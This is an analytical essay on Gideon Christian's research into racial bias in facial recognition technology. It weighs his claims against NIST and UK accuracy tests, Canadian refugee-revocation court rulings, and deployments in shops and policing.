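# Gideon Christian's research on racial bias in facial recognition technology

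## Christian's research, its funding, and how facial recognition works

Gideon Christian is a law professor at the University of Calgary who studies racial bias in artificial intelligence. Much of his work concerns facial recognition technology (FRT), software that turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers from other pictures. Christian argues that FRT makes more mistakes with Black and other racialized people (the usual Canadian term for people treated as non-white) than with white people, and the most with Black women. He says Canadian officials rely on it anyway, often in secret, even to decide whether a Black woman keeps her refugee status. He wants the law to require bias testing before anyone deploys these tools, and to let people contest a match that the government uses against them.

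### Background

Christian earned his first law degree at the University of Lagos in 2002, then a master's in law and technology (2008) and a doctorate (2014) at the University of Ottawa. Before joining the University of Calgary's law faculty in August 2019, he was a full-time lawyer in the National Litigation Sector of the federal Department of Justice, according to his faculty profile, *Dr. Gideon Christian*. He specialized there in the use of technology in large lawsuits involving the Government of Canada. Some of his publications from those years cover the same subject, including predictive coding, in which software learns from lawyers' choices which of many documents matter to a case, and how lawyers obtain Facebook evidence.

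This history helps explain Christian's later work. Much of his writing on facial recognition focuses on what a party to a legal case must disclose about the evidence it relies on. That party is usually the federal government, which he used to represent.

He now holds a University Excellence Research Chair in AI and Law, the university's own appointment, which was inspired by the federal Canada Research Chairs but is separate from them. According to India Education Diary's *University of Calgary Research Excellence Chairs welcomes 22 faculty*, the chair's funding comes from a fund under the university's president.

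In June 2022, Christian also joined the Calgary Police Service Technology Ethics Steering Committee, a permanent body that writes guidelines for algorithmic policing tools, including facial recognition. He said in the University of Calgary's *Professor joins police technology ethics committee* (2022) that he hoped to help design "a transparent framework" for such tools. This work fits his general position, since he criticizes FRT severely but does not call for its complete abolition.

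### Who paid for the research

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada funded the facial recognition project through its Contributions Program, which awarded Christian $50,000 for 2023–24. The exact sum may have been slightly lower. Proposal Forge, a website that republishes federal grant records, lists $49,772 going to the University of Calgary for a project with a matching description.

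According to that description, Christian planned to study race, gender and privacy problems in FRT, mainly in products that private companies develop in Canada, and in how businesses and government use them. He would draft guidelines for developers and look for ways to reform the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for businesses. He would also train graduate students, and run webinars and workshops with the Alberta Civil Liberties Research Centre, a research and education group in Calgary.

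The results appear on the project's page, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Mitigating Race, Gender, and Privacy Impacts of AI Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). They are:

- a website
- a peer-reviewed paper, in its pre-publication version
- an op-ed
- a blog post
- an article
- a public engagement item
- two podcasts

The page gives no titles for these, though Christian's publications from 2023 and 2024 fit several of them. According to the summary, the project also produced guidelines for the private and public sectors, but the list has no separate entry for them. Project authors write these summaries, and the regulator notes that the opinions are theirs and not necessarily its own. So the grant doesn't show that the Privacy Commissioner agrees with Christian about racial bias.

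Christian's profile also lists a much larger award of $250,000 from the New Frontiers in Research Fund, under the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), with Christian as co-principal investigator. The profile doesn't give the project's title, but SSHRC's *Award Recipients* for the fund's 2021 Exploration competition lists the grant under Tanvir Chowdhury, also of the University of Calgary. The project was a health data cooperative for immigrant communities, not facial recognition research. Members of such a cooperative pool their lab results, medical histories and smartwatch readings, and decide together who may use them. They might also earn money by sharing the data with drug companies or researchers.

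The team planned to recruit partners, interview people who knew existing cooperatives, and judge whether the idea could last and grow. The University of Calgary's *Research team receives funding from New Frontiers in Research Fund* (2022) lists the same aims and names eight team members. The plan covered privacy and legal frameworks, which is presumably why the team included a law professor, but it did not cover facial recognition.

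SSHRC supported Christian as a doctoral student, years before his research on facial recognition, but no record reviewed here links SSHRC money to that research. He is not among the Alberta recipients in SSHRC's *Award Recipients for Insight Development Grants* for 2024 or its *Awards Recipients for Insight Development Grants* for 2025. These lists cover only one SSHRC program, which awards smaller research grants, so he could have received an award under another, though his profile shows none.

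The profile lists other grants without giving their subjects. Christian was a co-applicant on the largest, $916,000 from the National Cybersecurity Consortium in 2023. He also received $15,000 from the Ontario Bar Association Foundation in 2023 and $16,000 from a Canadian Bar Association fund in 2021.

The newest grant, which is closer to the topic, came in May 2026, when the Canadian Race Relations Foundation gave $60,000 to the Alberta Civil Liberties Research Centre for a study of racial bias in police AI tools, with Christian as project and research lead. The University of Calgary's *UCalgary Law professor partners on project examining racial bias in AI tools* (2026) lists misidentification and heavier surveillance among the harms to Black communities that the team will examine. The funding that clearly went to facial recognition therefore totals about $50,000, plus some part of this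 $60,000. That is enough for legal research and public events, but it would cover little of a laboratory test of commercial software.

### The work from 2020 to 2026

Christian's work on facial recognition grew out of his research on AI in criminal justice. In October 2020 he published "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Racism and the Canadian Criminal Justice System" on Slaw, a Canadian legal website. There he defined "algorithmic racism", his term for race-based bias that enters decisions through AI tools. He continued this research and in 2024 published a framework for software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend.

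Christian turned next to immigration. In 2022 he appeared before the House of Commons immigration committee for two of its studies, one on unequal outcomes in immigration decisions and one on the acceptance of foreign students. The same year, the Federal Court ruled in the case of two Somali women who had lost their refugee status after officials matched their photographs with those of other people, which gave him a Canadian example to work from.

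Christian published most of his writing on facial recognition in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 he wrote a *Toronto Star* op-ed, "AI facial recognition technology: the black box hurting Black people", and in August an article for the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association on the technology's use in the immigration system. In January 2024 he wrote about its use in shops on ABlawg, the Calgary law faculty's blog. In March he wrote to the House of Commons industry committee about Bill C-27, the federal government's draft AI law, objecting that it had no specific provisions on racial bias and did not cover the government's own use of AI. In November he criticized ReportIn, a tool the border agency uses to check the faces and locations of people on Canada's deportation list.

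Christian makes the argument most fully in "The New Jim Crow", an article in the *McGill Law Journal* (volume 69, number 4) about racial bias in FRT and the technology's use in Canadian immigration. He compares the effects of FRT in refugee cases with those of Jim Crow, the system of laws that segregated Black Americans from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth. The profile listed the article as forthcoming in 2024, but the article's footnotes include dates as late as January 2025.

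From 2025 on, the record is more about Christian's public life than new scholarship on FRT. He took on the police AI project in 2026, and Africa Legal reported that he was one of five Alberta lawyers who received a Distinguished Service Award, in his case for legal scholarship. The University of Calgary's news index, *All articles*, also has an undated headline about a law professor, very likely Christian, who warned the Senate about AI and inequality.

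### How Christian builds the case

Christian reads court decisions and asks whether officials met their duty of procedural fairness, which requires them to tell people the case against them and let them answer it. He does not test software, and relies on other people's experiments for evidence that the technology makes more errors with some groups. Where the government has not disclosed what it does, he has filed information requests, including one to Ontario's transport ministry about how it shares data with federal immigration officials.

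Christian relies on other researchers' experiments, as legal scholars ordinarily do. This suits his legal argument well, since no experiment is needed to show that an official refused to disclose how a match came about. His factual claims are easier to challenge because they depend on how closely the systems tested in those experiments resemble the ones Canadian officials use, and those officials have seldom named their systems.

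In the University of Calgary's *Law professor explores racial bias implications in facial recognition technology* (2023), Christian put the error rate for Black women's faces at about 35 per cent, a figure he often uses, and the accuracy for white men at over 99 per cent. Those numbers come from a 2018 experiment by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on software that guesses whether a face is male or female. Guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them. A program could do badly at one and well at the other, so the relevant error rate depends on which task the software performs.

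### From a face to a match

An FRT system first finds the face in a picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network, which is a program trained on many examples, converts the result into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. Two photographs of the same person produce somewhat different templates because the light, the angle and the person's age affect the numbers, so it is a bit misleading to compare a template to a fingerprint, as people sometimes do.

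Developers train the network to make useful templates by feeding it many labelled photographs and adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar numbers and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Christian traces racial bias to this training. He told Saini (2023), in *Law professor tackles racial bias in AI facial recognition technology*, that a system trained mostly on data from white people will give biased results when used on a different population. This is plausible, because a network trained on few photographs of Black women may produce similar templates for different women.

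To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score from their templates. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold that the vendor or operator chooses, so a match does not prove that the pictures show the same person.

Facial recognition systems use such comparisons in two ways. Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether two images show the same person. A Canadian airport kiosk, for example, photographs the traveller and compares the picture with the one on the passport's chip. Identification, or one-to-many comparison, searches a database for the faces most like the one in a single image. Police do this when they have a picture of a suspect but no name.

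Either use can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a match between two different people, as when a shop's system mistakes an innocent customer for a known shoplifter. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person, as when a phone fails to unlock for its owner in bad light. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better system or better pictures will reduce both. A claim that a system is "99 per cent accurate" therefore means little unless we also know which error it counts, and at what threshold.

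The size of the database matters too. Suppose that, at some threshold, two different people match by mistake once in a million comparisons. At an airport kiosk, which makes one comparison per traveller, that risk is tiny. A search of a database with five million faces makes five million comparisons, and will turn up about five false matches on average even if the person in the picture is not there at all. In general, if *p* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* is the number of faces in the database, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. (This treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true.)

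Some systems don't use a threshold in a search and instead return the closest faces, perhaps twenty, for a human to review. Every search therefore produces candidates, even for someone who has never been in the database, and avoiding a false match depends heavily on how sceptical the reviewer is.

By the same arithmetic, a small gap in false match rates between racial groups can become a large gap in the chance of a false match when a whole database is searched. This example uses invented rates, a database of 100,000 people and a single threshold for everyone. If the false match rate for one group is one in a million, a search for a member of that group who is not in the database has roughly a 10 per cent chance of returning someone else. If the rate for another group is one in 100,000, the chance is about 63 per cent. Researchers call a real gap of this kind a demographic differential, and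 measuring it requires controlled tests on known faces.

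## What controlled accuracy tests show about race and skin colour

Christian relies mainly on four sets of tests: a 2012 study of police mugshots, a 2018 experiment on guessing gender, a very large American government test from 2019, and a British police test from 2023. From these he concludes that facial recognition makes more errors with people of colour, and the most with Black women. His conclusion fairly describes false positives in many systems, though not all. The results for false negatives are mixed. The 2018 experiment tested how well software guesses gender, which is a different task from facial recognition.

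### Two early experiments

Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, used 102,942 mugshots from the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, two of each person. They sorted people by sex, by age and by race or ethnicity (Black, white or Hispanic), and ran six programs on each group separately. Three were commercial products, two followed fixed rules without training, and one was a program the researchers could retrain on faces they chose. They allowed one false match per thousand comparisons in every group and measured how often each program matched two pictures of the same person.

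All three commercial products were least accurate for women, for Black people and for people aged 18 to 30. Christian describes this as lower accuracy for women and for Black people aged 18 to 30, which combines the separate results for race and age. Klare and colleagues did not test young Black people or Black women as separate groups.

The sixth program's results give some support to Christian's view that training data causes the bias. It did about 5 per cent better on Black faces after training only on Black faces than after training only on white and Hispanic ones. But when Klare and colleagues trained it on all three groups equally, it still did worse on Black faces than on white ones, and so did the two programs with no training. So unbalanced training explained only part of the gap. These programs are also very old for this field, so we can learn little about current products from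 their error rates.

Six years later, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face male or female. For this study, *Gender Shades*, they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The error rate never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men, but it reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, which is poor given that random guessing would be wrong only about half the time.

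These programs never compared two faces, so the results can't support Christian's figure of over 99 per cent for *identifying* white men. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained about this use of the gender studies in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, noting that people had widely cited them as evidence against face recognition algorithms the studies had not tested.

Christian also writes that the experiment revealed that developers' training data contained mostly white men. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two public benchmarks, collections of photographs that researchers use to test software, and found that 79.6 per cent of the people in one and 86.2 per cent in the other had lighter skin. They did not examine the companies' training photographs, which may well have had the same imbalance.

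### The American government test of 2019

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, tested whether recognition software had similar problems. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa photographs, pictures from applications for immigration benefits, and snapshots from border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so the researchers used country of birth for the rest. They did not measure skin colour.

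False positive rates varied most between groups, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In one-to-one comparisons of good photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and Black and Asian people also had higher rates than white people. Some algorithms from Chinese developers, however, made few false matches among East Asian faces.

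False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three, and the differences did not always run in the direction Christian's summary would suggest. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate. Grother and colleagues warned that this might have nothing to do with race, because faces change over time and the interval between the two photographs may have differed between groups. In the border snapshots, which are of poorer quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates.

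Klare and colleagues found more failures to recognize Black people in mugshots and NIST found fewer, but the two results could easily have the same cause, because the teams set their thresholds differently. NIST used one threshold for everyone, as nearly all real systems do. If an algorithm tends to give pairs of Black faces higher similarity scores, whether or not they show the same person, a single threshold will produce more false positives and fewer false negatives for Black people. Klare and colleagues held the false match rate equal across groups, which in effect means a stricter threshold for Black faces and therefore more missed matches.

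The NIST tests of one-to-many search matter most for Christian's subject. One trial used a database of 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women, all aged 20 to 40. With many algorithms, searches for Black women who were not in the database produced about ten times as many false positives as searches for Black men. In a separate trial with Black and white men, most algorithms missed Black men less often.

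However, some developers, including the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, supplied search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. NEC's algorithm was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, also noted that the most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate. Christian reports NIST's findings on false positives correctly, including the one about Black women, but he leaves out these exceptions and the results on false negatives. A reader of his work could easily conclude that every product has the same flaw.

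### The British police test of 2023

Christian's fourth source, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), evaluated NEC's NeoFace V4, a system in police use, for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. His team recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for film extras, and had them walk past police cameras among the summer crowds in London and Cardiff. The team later compared the video with a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, both with and without the recruits' pictures added.

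At the software's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognized recruits on 89 per cent of their passes when their pictures were on the watchlist. The figure was 83 per cent for Black women and 90 per cent for everyone else. Christian cites this to show that the software did particularly badly with Black women. If there were no real gap, chance would produce one at least this large about 5.1 per cent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance. With only 60 Black women in the test, the result is weak evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show that there was none. It also concerns false negatives, where the system fails to recognize someone on the watchlist, while Christian worries mostly about false positives.

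The number of false positives depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.64 there were none. At 0.6 a handful of recruits had one, too few to compare groups reliably. At 0.56, false positives affected 22 Black recruits, 8 Asian recruits and 3 white recruits, although white recruits accounted for 45 per cent of the passes and Black recruits for 29 per cent. That imbalance was statistically significant.

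Police and campaigners drew opposite conclusions from this. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, published on a police website, emphasized that the system had settings with no significant difference between groups. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British civil liberties group, replied that the test had confirmed race and sex biases, which police could merely reduce by choosing the right settings. Both descriptions are accurate, because the bias depends on the setting police choose. Mansfield told members of parliament that he did not believe the police used the low thresholds at which the bias appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

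The police also announced that searches with still photographs showed no demographic variation. That is true in a narrow sense, since the correct person came first whenever they were in the database. But Mansfield found that most of the high-scoring wrong matches in those searches came from photographs of Black recruits, so the underlying tendency was the same as in the video.

### Why error rates differ

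Christian mostly blames training photographs, and he has reasonable grounds. The 2012 retraining experiment supports his view, as does the success of some Chinese algorithms with East Asian faces, presumably because their developers trained them on many such faces. NIST's current page on the subject, *FRTE Demographics*, also lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause of false positives.

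Poor lighting causes a different problem. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that manufacturers calibrate default camera settings for lighter skin. A badly exposed photograph of a dark-skinned person loses detail, and the software may fail to match it with a good one. NIST also gives the example of a camera that photographs very tall or short people's faces at an angle because nobody adjusts it for their height. These faults mainly raise false negatives. They would explain why people born in Africa and the Caribbean did worse in hurried border snapshots, while Black people did well in mugshots, for which police control the lighting.

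Better cameras would therefore not remove the gap in false positives, which NIST found even in excellent photographs. The gap arises when an algorithm gives photos of two different people higher similarity scores in one group than in another, and the operator applies the same threshold to everyone. Better training might narrow the gap, but NIST did not retrain any algorithm or investigate what caused its results.

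### An illustrative search

The effect of a tenfold gap depends on how common the errors are. Suppose police search a list of 10,000 faces for someone who is not on it, and the false match rate per comparison is 1 in 100,000 for group A and 1 in 10,000 for group B. With these invented rates, about 10 per cent of searches for people in group A would return at least one wrong person, compared with about 63 per cent for group B.

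If the operator then raises the threshold until both rates fall a thousandfold, group B still has ten times the risk of group A, but the chance of a false match in a search falls to about 0.1 per cent for group B and 0.01 per cent for group A. A ratio between groups is therefore of little use without the rates themselves.

NIST cautions that this arithmetic does not apply to every product, because some search algorithms do more than compare the picture with each face in turn. Only a direct test can show how those algorithms perform for each group.

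### The industry's reply and the systems in use

The Security Industry Association (2020), an American trade group, made a similar point about NIST's 2019 results, stressing that false match rates could be below 1 per cent even where the differences between groups were large. It cited Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who argued in a paper that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist.

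The industry has a good case about the best algorithms, given what NIST found for Idemia and NEC. The 1 per cent figure is much less reassuring because it applies to a single comparison. At that rate, a search of 10,000 faces would produce about 100 false matches. "Below 1 per cent" is therefore a very low bar for a police search, though good algorithms do far better than that.

NIST now publishes a table that makes it easier to tell good products from bad. For each one-to-one algorithm that developers submit, it gives the lowest and highest false match rates among groups defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio of the East African rate to the East European one. NIST last updated the table in March 2025. The figures may not apply to a government that bought its software years ago or uses much worse photographs than NIST does. Grother and colleagues advised operators to test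 their own algorithm on their own pictures.

Britain did something close to this with its police national database, and the results were bad. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. They use software from Cognitec, a company whose earlier product was one of the three that Klare and colleagues tested in 2012. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers reused the photographs of Mansfield's recruits and ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in a database of about 180,000 images. These are the percentages of searches that returned at least one wrong person above the threshold:

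| Threshold | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 8.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people of both sexes, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. This supports Christian's claim about Black women much more strongly than the 2023 test he cites. A threshold of 0.9 eliminated the false positives but created another inequality. When the right person was in the database, the system found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people.

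The Home Office did not say which threshold the police used, but it wrote that the system finds a true match in over 99 per cent of searches at the operational setting. The laboratory measured 97.4 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.8. The police setting was therefore probably about 0.8 or lower, where roughly a tenth or more of searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false positive.

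Such an error puts people already in the database at risk, since a search can turn them into suspects. The person wrongly matched usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photograph. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would wrongly come up first if the search photographs had the same mix of race and sex as people under arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9 per cent of these candidates, though they make up about 1 per cent of the arrests in the laboratory's data. White men, who make up about 69 per cent of the arrests, would be 29 per cent of the candidates. Even so, changing the mix of search photographs could affect the candidate list more than the algorithm's bias did.

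Real searches could give worse results than these tests because police often use images from security cameras, doorbells and dashcams, whereas the recruits' photographs were generally clear. Human review, which the laboratory did not test, could improve the results. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match and look for other evidence before acting on it. It is still unclear how much bias these checks remove, and the government asked the police inspectorate to look into it.

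The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned operational tests for early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Idemia's algorithm for the department's new face-matching service, and the National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested a live system from Corsight. Both tests reused the 2022 photographs. This makes the products easier to compare, but it also means much of the British evidence depends on the same 400 or so faces, only about 60 of which belong to Black women.

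## What court cases and deployments show

Christian's most distinctive evidence comes from Federal Court cases in which the government challenged people's refugee status after matching their photographs with someone else's. He argues that these cases show immigration officials secretly using facial recognition against Black refugees. The rulings support much of his complaint about secrecy. But only one of the three cases he discusses most establishes that anyone used the technology, and the woman in that case lost. The court did not find any match to be wrong in the rulings described here.

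This is partly because the Federal Court doesn't rule on who a refugee is. The government can ask the Refugee Protection Division, the tribunal that decides refugee claims, to revoke a person's refugee status for misrepresenting their identity. A person who loses there has no right of appeal and must ask the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge checks whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable. If either was not, the judge normally sends the case to a new panel for another hearing.

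### Barre: a secret method

The Federal Court case *Barre v The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2022) involved Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, refugees whom the tribunal had accepted as Somalis in 2017 and 2018. The government later said they were Kenyans who had entered Canada under other names on study permits shortly before claiming refugee status. Its evidence included photographs of the women beside photographs of two Kenyan students.

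The women suspected that officials had used Clearview AI, an American company's tool that searches faces copied from the internet, to find the students. They asked how the match was made, but the government refused to explain, citing the Privacy Act, and the tribunal accepted this. The tribunal also reasoned that the border agency would certainly not use an app banned in Canada, since Clearview had stopped offering its service there in July 2020.

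Justice Avvy Go set the decision aside. The tribunal had cited a section of the Privacy Act that covers information from the federal police's work for provinces and municipalities. That work had nothing to do with the case, and the government's lawyer conceded that the tribunal should not have relied on the section. Clearview's departure in 2020 also proved little, because the photographs dated from 2016 and 2017. Go found the tribunal's own comparison of the faces inadequate too. The tribunal saw "great similarities" between Hosh and one student without saying what they were, and it decided that Barre was the other student after admitting it could not compare their ears or hair.

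In *AI Facial Recognition Technology in the Canadian Immigration System*, Christian incorrectly writes that Go accepted both that officials had used facial recognition and that it was, as the women described it, an unreliable pseudoscience. Go wrote that the comparisons might be in doubt *if* software had produced them, and that if a human analyst had made them, the tribunal still needed to establish that. The word "pseudoscience" appears only in her summary of the women's argument. She did accept, based on studies the women submitted, that facial recognition is more likely to misidentify women of colour than white women. Those studies included *Gender Shades*, which tested how well software guesses gender.

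The women also asked the court to declare them Somali citizens, but Justice Go declined and sent the case to a new panel. *Barre* is therefore good evidence that officials hid their method and that the tribunal let them, but it doesn't show what the method was.

The suspicion that officials used Clearview seems weak to me, since the students' photographs apparently came from the government's own immigration files. If officials did use software, it was more likely a program that searched those files.

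### AB: a match from a driver's licence

Facial recognition played a part in *AB v The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*, a 2023 Federal Court case. AB, a woman from Cameroon, received refugee status in 2014 and later applied for an Ontario driver's licence. The provincial transport ministry's software matched her picture with that of another woman, NP, who had entered Canada on a Cameroonian passport about five weeks before AB said she arrived. The federal government then applied to revoke AB's status.

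AB asked the tribunal to summon an employee of the transport ministry to testify. The tribunal refused and said it was not relying on the software. It compared four photographs itself and listed the matching features, including a discoloured spot on the white of one eye that was visible in all four. The two women's personal details were also strikingly similar. The tribunal also did not believe that AB had travelled through France to Canada without learning the name on her passport.

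The court dismissed AB's case in January 2023. Christian describes the match and the tribunal's refusal to summon the employee, but leaves out that AB lost. The omission is serious because *AB* is his one clear example of facial recognition in a refugee case, and the court found it reasonable to conclude that AB and NP were the same person.

The tribunal's comparison was not an independent check on the software, because the program had picked out NP's picture for its resemblance to AB's. The pictures would probably have looked alike to the panel even if they showed different women. The spot in the eye and the matching personal details are better evidence. The court did not decide whether the tribunal should have summoned the employee, because AB did not raise that issue there.

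Christian filed a freedom of information request with Ontario's transport ministry to find out what allowed the province to pass the match to federal officials. The only agreement the ministry disclosed dates from July 1983. He doubts that this agreement could justify the transfer, and the passage he quotes supports him, because it provides for federal institutions to give personal information to Ontario, whereas AB's information went from Ontario to federal officials. The transfer may still have been lawful, because a statute could permit it without an agreement. Christian also sent a request to the border agency, which did not answer for a long time.

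### Abdulle: a claim without evidence

The Federal Court case *Abdulle v The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023) concerned another woman who said she was Somali but whom the government identified as a Kenyan student. Christian describes it as a revocation case, but the government had instead appealed the original grant of status and won at the appeal tribunal.

Nadia Saed Abdulle argued that officials must have used facial recognition, because nobody could search more than a million immigration applications a year by hand. The government replied that it had used "traditional investigation techniques" but did not describe them. Justice Richard Mosley called the weaknesses of facial recognition "common knowledge", but he dismissed her argument as speculation because she had never asked the appeal tribunal to order disclosure.

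Christian says that Abdulle lost on a technicality, which fairly describes how her argument about facial recognition failed but omits the rest of the case. Abdulle had admitted that she and her supporting witness lied to the first tribunal about knowing each other in Somalia, and Mosley treated her misrepresentations as part of the reason the appeal tribunal could reject her identity.

Christian also treats "traditional investigation techniques" as code for facial recognition. The phrase is evasive, but officials would not have needed to look through a million applications. The Kenyan student had landed in Toronto two days before Abdulle said she did, and an officer who checked only young Kenyan women arriving that week might have had a short list. So the government may have been telling the truth, though nobody tested its account.

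In his 2023 article, Christian counted five people who had gone to court after losing refugee status because of what he described as facial recognition evidence. All were Black, and four were women. But only AB's match is known to have come from facial recognition.

The border agency contacted him that August to deny that it used the technology in immigration enforcement. He answered that this seemed contrary to the facts in *Barre*, but that case never established that the agency had used it. An older case better supports his reply. In 2016, Biometric Update's *Canada Border Services Agency's use of facial recognition flags man* reported that the agency had run one man's licence photograph through Alberta's motor vehicle database. The system rated one photograph of a man with a different name as a 100 per cent match, and the agency tried to deport him. In both that case and *AB*, the search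 went through a province's licensing system, so an agency could benefit from facial recognition without having its own software.

### Later rulings

Later cases suggest that Christian's worry about race applies whether or not a computer made the match. In the Federal Court's *Omar v The Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness* (2023), the tribunal had revoked Omar's status solely because he looked like a Kenyan student in photographs. Justice Anne Turley noticed that the panel member had used almost identical words to describe a resemblance in another man's case. The member also claimed to have observed Omar's face carefully at the hearing, but the hearing was held by video and his picture froze at least three times.

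Turley set the decision aside and repeated the court's warnings about unconscious racial bias when people compare faces. She did not decide whether the government had to disclose its methods.

In July 2024, Justice Michael Battista of the Federal Court held in *Ali v The Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that refugees who face revocation of their status must be told the source of the evidence against them and how officials obtained it. The government's lawyer had told the tribunal that officials found the photographs in the case through a "manual process" and used no facial recognition. The tribunal accepted this and ruled that the method was irrelevant, but Battista held that the lawyer's assurance was not enough.

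Abdiqani Ibrahim Ali also had unusually good evidence that he was not Kenyan. He had travelled to Kenya and obtained a government letter saying that a check of his biometrics found no trace of Kenyan citizenship. The tribunal rejected the letter, partly because someone other than its author had signed it. Battista found this unreasonable and noted that the tribunal had treated the letter much more strictly than the government's photographs. He sent the case back without ruling that the match was wrong.

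This ruling supports Christian's legal argument much better than *Barre* does, because it requires disclosure regardless of whether a person or a program found the match. Other refugees have had less success. According to Battista's Federal Court ruling, another judge had found no unfairness four months earlier in the case of a different man named Ali. That man had asked only for an assurance that officials did not use facial recognition, and he got one. In a 2023 case, the court held that the refugee had waived the right to object.

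Photographs can still help the government win. In January 2026, the Federal Court upheld the revocation of a brother's and sister's status in *Siyad v The Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness* (2026). The government had again presented photographs of Kenyan students, but the tribunal also found that the siblings had misrepresented their identities and that the sister had used three different identities. The judge did not mention facial recognition.

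### Other uses in Canada and the United States

The border agency openly uses facial recognition in ReportIn, the app for people on Canada's deportation list. According to CTV News' *How the CBSA plans to use facial recognition*, the agency said enrolment would be voluntary and people could report in person instead. Petra Molnar of York University's refugee law lab questioned whether people facing deportation could truly consent, given how much power the agency has over them.

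ReportIn checks whether the user is the person who enrolled, so the error that matters most to an honest user is a false negative. Someone reporting on time would then need an officer to resolve the mismatch. The refugee cases concern false positives, and evidence about false positives among Black women can't be used to estimate how often ReportIn will fail to recognize them.

Shops have used the technology much less openly. British Columbia's privacy commissioner reported in 2023 on four Canadian Tire stores that had scanned customers' faces to look for suspected shoplifters. The commissioner found that the stores had not properly notified customers or obtained their consent, and that they lacked a good enough reason to collect the images. These findings concern privacy and would stand even if the software worked equally well for everyone.

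The case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, was more directly about race. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, alleged that Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Employees followed customers around the shops, searched them or accused them of theft. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition.

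According to the Commission, about 80 per cent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The company's choice of locations therefore left Black and Asian customers more exposed to errors, apart from any bias in the software.

In December 2025, Edmonton police began a trial of body cameras from the American company Axon that compare faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Christian criticized the trial. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras but received no alerts on the street, and staff reviewed the matches later. The police said the tool was meant to keep officers safe, while Axon described the trial as early research and not a product launch. A trial like this could show how many matches were wrong and how many faces were scanned, which the court cases can't,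 but only if the police publish the results by race.

### False arrests in the United States

Christian wrote in 2023 that all documented wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition in the United States involved Black people. He later listed six, three of them in Detroit. His summary seems to have been accurate for the cases widely known at the time, but it is no longer true. The *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, and more have come to light since.

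At least two of the people arrested are not Black. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in September 2023 after a casino's system matched him with a man the casino had banned. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition in a bank fraud investigation and wrongly identified her as a suspect.

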